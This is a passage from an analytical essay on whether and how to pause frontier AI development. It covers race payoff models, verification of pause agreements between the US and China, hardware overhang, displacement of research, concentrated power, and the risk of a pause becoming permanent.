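With the payoffs in the table and a 15 percent danger from each system, a country should pause if it thinks there is at least a 58 percent chance that its rival is pausing too. That threshold rises to 82 percent if the danger is 12 percent, and falls to 24 percent if the danger is 20 percent. Evidence that AI is dangerous can therefore make an agreement easier to reach, even if the countries trust each other no more than before.

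Others think a rival could break any agreement too easily. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, co-author of *Existential Risk and Growth*, who wrote in 2024 that governments that took AI seriously would also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind forever. It also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who says that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building AGI and "firing" it are the same action. A victim of cheating would have no chance to retaliate.

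Both objections are strongest if a country could finish a system in secret. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), as summarised by Gan, find that two companies can keep racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. They also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for the companies to slow down. An agreement therefore needs to reveal cheating while there is still time to respond.

### How far ahead is the United States?

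The time available depends partly on the American lead over China, which the AI Futures Project puts at four to eight months. If the United States stopped, China would need about a year to catch up according to the AI Futures Project, or about six months according to MIRI. All three figures are judgments rather than direct measurements.

A country can take longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes that the follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy. If catching up takes 12 months, a six-month lead implies that about 80 percent of the follower's progress initially comes from copying. The share is 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead.

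In Gan's main scenario, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Better security that halved the rate of copying would lengthen this to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity instead, as limits on chips might do, would lengthen it to 13.3 months.

Its lead gives the United States some room to pause alone. If both countries race in Gan's scenario, the global risk of catastrophe is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research, reduces it to 29 percent, and a mutual pause of the same length reduces it to 27 percent. An agreement also allows a longer pause, since the follower would overtake a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months. A mutual pause of 24 months reduces the risk to 7 percent.

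These results assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the risk is 94 percent after the leader's 12-month pause and 79 percent after the 24-month mutual pause.

A rule that reduces the leader's own risk can also increase the global risk. The monthly risk ceiling modestly lowers the leader's risk but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slows down late, which gives the follower time to catch up by building an equally dangerous system.

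### What would an agreement have to verify?

Inspectors would have to check chips, data centres, training runs and research to establish that neither country was advancing its AI in secret. They would also have to find any violation before the cheating country gained a decisive lead. Inspections would deter cheating only if the other country were willing to respond.

Gan calculates how much monitoring is needed to deter cheating on a mutual pause. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause and 1 from a mutual race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts and the cheater gets only 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Detection therefore doesn't have to be nearly certain to deter cheating,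 but at this threshold a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

The agreement becomes harder to enforce over time because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. The visible gap between their AI systems stays the same, but a secret project that starts later has more computing power and catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of detecting a secret project in time, and monitoring becomes more expensive.

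Both countries will pay for monitoring only as long as it costs less than the 1.5 they each gain by not racing. In the main example, the cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, when the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. The table shows how this date changes.

| Change to the example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
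| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 months |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 months |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and no longer relies on copying | It cannot start |

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, so the dates are not forecasts. The mechanism matters more. In the model, the time to respond shrinks because computing power grows, so a pause agreement that also stopped the growth in chips would keep that time from shrinking. Inspectors who checked only training runs would miss the growth in chips. The AI Futures Project's plan includes a five-year pause, which would need cheaper monitoring or other safeguards to last that long.

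A very dangerous race can make the threat to restart development less believable. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, a race at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than restart, even after catching the follower cheating, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk from a race is low enough for the threat to work, but the agreement can last only until month 10.4.

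Gan assumes that each country wants to cheat even if the other complies. If the danger is high enough, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to comply as long as the other does. Monitoring then only has to reassure each side that the other is complying. The amount of monitoring an agreement needs therefore depends on how dangerous each government thinks a secret advance would be to itself.

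Good monitoring could still cause trouble when a rival is close to building superintelligence. Tan points out that a country can safely take its time if inspectors confirm that its rival is far from finishing, but may rush out an unsafe system of its own if they find that the rival is almost done. Tan would combine inspections with a promise to share the benefits, so that coming second is less frightening.

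### War, loss of control and concentrated power

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three risks: China could overtake it, the rivalry could lead to war, or both countries could lose control of AI. Winning the race removes only the first risk.

The risk of war could rise well before anyone builds superintelligence. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might hand launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had compromised its forces. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would add to the existing tension between China and the United States over the island.

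A deliberate attack to stop a rival's AI programme is harder to imagine, because both countries have nuclear weapons, cyberattacks might not work, and many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues note that this complacency makes preventive war less likely but also makes leaders more likely to ignore the danger of losing control of AI. If one country's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly, its rival might take the threat seriously enough to risk nuclear war.

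Aschenbrenner argues that the danger of losing control is a reason for the United States to build a large lead, so that it can give up part of that lead to work on safety when superintelligence is close. Gan's results show that a lead can allow time for a pause. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan works only if China accepts falling behind without attacking and the American government uses the lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about safety.

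An American victory could also concentrate power within the United States. Aschenbrenner worries that superintelligence could make a totalitarian government permanent, but Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. The simple race models leave out this risk because they treat each country as one player with one payoff.

Suppose citizens consider permanent rule by a small group at home as bad as losing to the rival, which is worth −3 in the payoff table. If each system poses a 5 percent danger, racing against a paused rival would benefit citizens only if the chance of such rule after winning were below about 13 percent. Leaders who expected to belong to the ruling group might still want to race.

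Countries could reduce the danger of losing control of superintelligence without first agreeing to slow down. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think governments have a similar reason to share solutions to alignment, because no country benefits when a rival loses control.

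## Could a pause leave the world worse off?

A pause could do harm even if every rival complied with it. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might backfire, although he thinks a short pause just before launch could be worthwhile. Some are political. For example, if people warn of a catastrophe and none comes, the public may stop listening. Others would affect how dangerous superintelligence is when it arrives, or whether it arrives at all.

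### Hardware that piles up

If companies stop training more capable models while chipmakers keep making chips, unused computing power builds up, and better algorithms can too. Researchers call this unused capacity an overhang. When the pause ends, developers could use all of it at once and pass in months through stages that would otherwise have taken years.

If a lab's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, it would grow 16-fold during a two-year pause. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over two years, that would add an eightfold gain, so the lab could restart with the equivalent of 128 times the computing power it used for its last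 model.

Without the pause, the lab would have reached the same point in the same two years, so the overhang doesn't put it further ahead. But the world loses the intermediate models, which would have let researchers find faults and given society time to adapt. In Gan's model, a faster restart is slightly safer, but that changes if faster steps are more dangerous. Suppose the lab covers two years of progress in six months, and the yearly step risk rises with the square of the speed, as in one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's cases. The total step risk would then be four times as high as at the normal pace, and safety work during the pause would have to remove three-quarters of it just to offset the increase.

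Governments could limit the production of chips as well as their use, or they could slow the restart. If each new model could use at most twice the effective computing power of the one before, a 128-fold overhang would take seven steps to use up, or 14 months with two months of testing at each step. Carlsmith favours something similar, with limits continuing at each new level of ability. He thinks it is a mistake to picture one long pause after which the race resumes unchanged.

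Slowing the restart would not help if the pause lasted too long. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause continues until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware, and by then nobody could govern it.

### Work that moves elsewhere

A pause might stop only the developers who obey it. Bostrom warns that work could continue in secret, or move to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent alignment work. *We're not ready*, an earlier essay, supports a worldwide pause but leaves open whether a partial one would be good.

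Secret research on algorithms would be the hardest part to stop. At the rate of algorithmic progress Carlsmith cites, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. He expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, although automated research could speed up progress.

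Carlsmith sees a parallel in the international ban on biological weapons, which had no effective way to verify compliance. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for many years despite the ban. An AI project should be easier to find than a weapons laboratory, but only as long as it needs a large data centre.

He is more optimistic about stopping companies within one country, where governments already outlaw some dangerous research and can enforce the law themselves. He also thinks a large coalition that controlled computing power could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. Displacement is therefore a stronger argument against a pause of several decades than against one of a year or two, provided the shorter pause covers military projects.

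### Powers that outlast the danger

Bostrom also lists the risk that a strong apparatus for enforcing a pause would move the world towards totalitarianism. The power enforcers need depends on what they have to check. Checking data centres requires inspectors and records of chip sales. To make sure nobody anywhere was improving algorithms, governments would have to watch researchers closely, which Carlsmith finds much more frightening.

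A regulator doesn't need to own the technology it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers still compete. Carlsmith thinks a domestic AI regulator could work in much the same way, so a pause within one country wouldn't have to put AI development under a single authority.

International approval is harder because no comparable neutral body exists. Before allowing a new model, an international regulator would have to examine the developer's methods. The United States would expect any Chinese staff to pass those methods on to the Chinese government, which might use them in a secret project. Countries could avoid this by sharing all their methods, but the leading country would give up its advantage, possibly to an authoritarian government. They could also merge their work into one project or let a dominant country decide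 which models to allow, but either would concentrate power.

One of Carlsmith's central worries about restraint is that it could concentrate power. But he points out that unrestrained development also concentrates power, and that a pause could give people time to strengthen checks and balances. Mowshowitz accepts that people cannot steer AI without giving some group the means to do so, and wants people to work out the best way to do that. Carlsmith suggests several independent oversight bodies, transparency rules and powers that expire. These would help against a regulator that tried to stay in charge too long, but would do little against a country that had already used AI to gain overwhelming military superiority.

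### Pause to do what?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks supporters of a pause what they would do with the time. Without a good use for it, people would die waiting for cures while the pause added little safety. In Gan's scenario, most of the benefit of a one-year pause disappears if the lab uses its computing power to serve customers instead of doing safety research.

Carlsmith would use a pause mainly for alignment research, with AI doing much of the work because human researchers are too few and too slow. The rules of the pause would therefore have to leave researchers with capable models and plenty of computing power. Yudkowsky and his co-author, Nate Soares, would use the time to make people intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem themselves. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, since the enhanced people would still have to do the research. Another idea is to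 copy human brains in enough detail to run them on computers. Fewer than 500 people work directly on this, so a large increase in effort could speed it up, but Carlsmith still expects it to take longer than building AI that can do alignment research.

A two-year pause could be useful to someone who trusts AI to help with alignment but nearly useless to someone who is waiting for more intelligent humans.

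People also disagree about when a pause would be most productive. Bostrom prefers a late pause, when researchers can study the finished system, and warns that an early one could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again. Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, argues in *AI pause* (2026) that an early pause would make later ones easier, because it would create the machinery for them and show the public that pausing is possible. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, also argues against waiting until AI reaches human level.

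Readers of *AI pause* tested Grace's claim against the pandemic measures that began in 2020. One reader thought the measures had created organised opposition to repeating them. Others replied that a pause in AI research would hardly disturb daily life, and that the rapid vaccine programme had provided a model for next time. The pandemic suggests that a first attempt helps the next one only if people believe it worked, so wasting an early pause could make a later one harder to get.

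The same readers discussed a case from mid-2026, when the US government restricted some of Anthropic's newest models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Some saw this as already a pause, though only on releases. One predicted that nobody would use the pause to do anything valuable for safety. Another judged it roughly neutral, because it only slightly weakened the incentive to develop new models and made it much harder for outsiders to examine the models inside the companies. These are opinions, but they identify a weakness in any pause that stops sales and lets training continue.

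### A stop that never ends

A temporary pause could become permanent if it caused funding to collapse. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress is driven by Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, and by rising investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would break that momentum and probably cause an AI winter, a long collapse in funding like those the field has had before. On this view, now may be the best chance to build superintelligence, and never building it would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

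AI research recovered from its earlier winters, and judging by rough figures, another winter would slow progress without ending it. If Moore's law alone doubled computing power every two years, computing power would take four years to grow as much as it does in one year at Gan's rate. But if algorithms also kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, effective computing power would still grow at a little over half its present pace. If algorithms improved half as fast, it would grow at about a third of its present pace. wolajacy has some reason to expect worse, citing a chart in which the exponential trend in AI disappears after controlling for investment.

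This argument also conflicts with the worry about overhang, because chips pile up only if companies keep buying them, and a winter comes only if companies stop. A pause could not fully cause both, so an opponent of a pause has to say which is more likely.

Bostrom is more concerned that people would keep finding reasons to wait. He compares them to a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water but balks at the edge each time. Delays could also repeat without any weakness of will, because if the people in charge are usually neither very old nor very ill, each generation of them may prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but a single dominant country or an international body with broad discretion might delay indefinitely.

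Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a pause is unlikely to lead to a very long failure to restart development. She compares those who fear this to a person on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is so valuable, future people are unlikely to forget about it, and she sees no reason to think they would be less able to act than people today. She admits she may be missing something. Her reply works well against the worry that interest or money will run out, but less well against Bostrom's mechanism, in which each generation remembers the benefits and still puts them off.

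OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 both ended within two weeks. They are weak evidence about how long a pause under a treaty would last, because the company had a commercial reason to resume and needed nobody's permission. Carlsmith thinks a permanent halt would be a serious mistake, but doubts that it is possible, because any attempt at restraint would be too easy to evade. A pause that is easy to evade is unlikely to last forever, so the risk of a permanent halt comes mainly from the strictest worldwide bans.

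In the build-or-test example with a 10 percent danger, pausing was better only if the chance of the pause becoming permanent was below 32 percent. Grace's "low" is presumably below that figure and wolajacy's "probably" above it. With a 30 percent danger, pausing is better no matter how likely the pause is to become permanent, because building untested is worse than never building.

Under the impersonal view, the acceptable risk of a pause becoming permanent is much lower if never building superintelligence would lose nearly as much of the future as extinction would. A pause that cut the chance of extinction from 10 to 5 percent would then stop being worthwhile once the chance of never restarting passed about 5 percent. Grace also writes that the stakes of regulating too much are tiny compared with those of regulating too little. That holds if regulation only delays superintelligence, but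 never building it would also be a large loss.

### Building the brakes

Carlsmith distinguishes restraining AI now from "building the brakes", or giving society the ability to restrain it later if stronger evidence shows the need. He thinks the case for both is strong in principle, especially for the brakes. His basic argument is that safety work takes time, and that opponents of restraint who admit humanity might survive only by slowing down are in effect planning to die in those cases.

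He accepts that delay has risks. He puts the average person's yearly risk of death at about 0.75 percent, well below Bostrom's 2.5 percent, and the yearly risk of a catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that reduction each year for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

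In practice, he also counts concentrated power, ground lost to authoritarian countries, political backlash and overhangs among the downsides of restraint. He accepts that these could outweigh the benefits of an available form of restraint even when a significant risk of misalignment remains.

People who reject a pause today can still want the tools to pause later. Amodei considers a pause undesirable but signed the employees' letter asking for such tools. Anyone who agrees with Bostrom that the best pause is short and late needs a way to stop at the right moment, and Grace doubts that this is possible without preparation. A reader of *AI pause* replied that the US government could quickly order the big American labs to stop, but that an arrangement with China would take longer. Another reader expected governments to agree on a start date two years ahead. In Li and colleagues' examples, even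 an ideal observer had less than a year left on average after detecting an intelligence explosion, so work on a treaty that takes two years has to begin before detection.

The build-or-test example gives a rough value for brakes. With a 30 percent danger, stopping to test is worth 0.39 and an untested launch is worth −0.5, a difference of 0.89. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that evidence will justify stopping, and that brakes would make stopping possible in half of those cases. The brakes are then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.89, or about 0.09, which equals the value of nearly two years of ordinary AI progress in the same example. Someone who expects never to use the brakes could therefore still think they are worth building.

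This argument will not persuade people whose main fear is the power to stop AI, because a mechanism for pausing it would give someone that power. They have more reason to accept tools that verify what a data centre is doing than a standing authority that can shut it down.

### Matching the design to the objection

Bostrom considers a pause least risky when a leading developer uses up its own lead to take one. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but at present it might last only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but would carry more risk of bureaucracy and military exemptions. He thinks a moratorium based on practical judgement would be less likely to become permanent than one driven by a general movement against AI. A worldwide ban with good verification could cover military work, but it would be more likely to become permanent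 because development could not continue anywhere.

Most remedies for one problem make another worse.

| Problem | What would help | What it could make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware piles up | Limit chip production, or restart in small steps | Chip limits drive away investment |
| Work moves elsewhere | Include rival countries and military projects | Enforcement needs more power, and the ban is harder to end |
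| Enforcers gain too much power | Check only large data centres, for a short time | Secret work on algorithms continues |
| Nobody uses the time for safety | Reserve computing for safety research, or pause late | Researchers need capable models, and a late pause may come too late |
| The pause never ends | Set an expiry date and a test for restarting | The pause may end before AI is safe |

Carlsmith warns against making the end of a pause depend on formal proof or near-total agreement that AI is safe, because other dangers continue while people wait. An expiry date avoids this problem only if renewal is uncertain. Suppose a pause expires every two years unless governments renew it. If each renewal has a 70 percent chance of passing, the pause has about a 3 percent chance of lasting more than 20 years. If renewal becomes routine, with a 95 percent chance each time, that rises to about 60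 percent.
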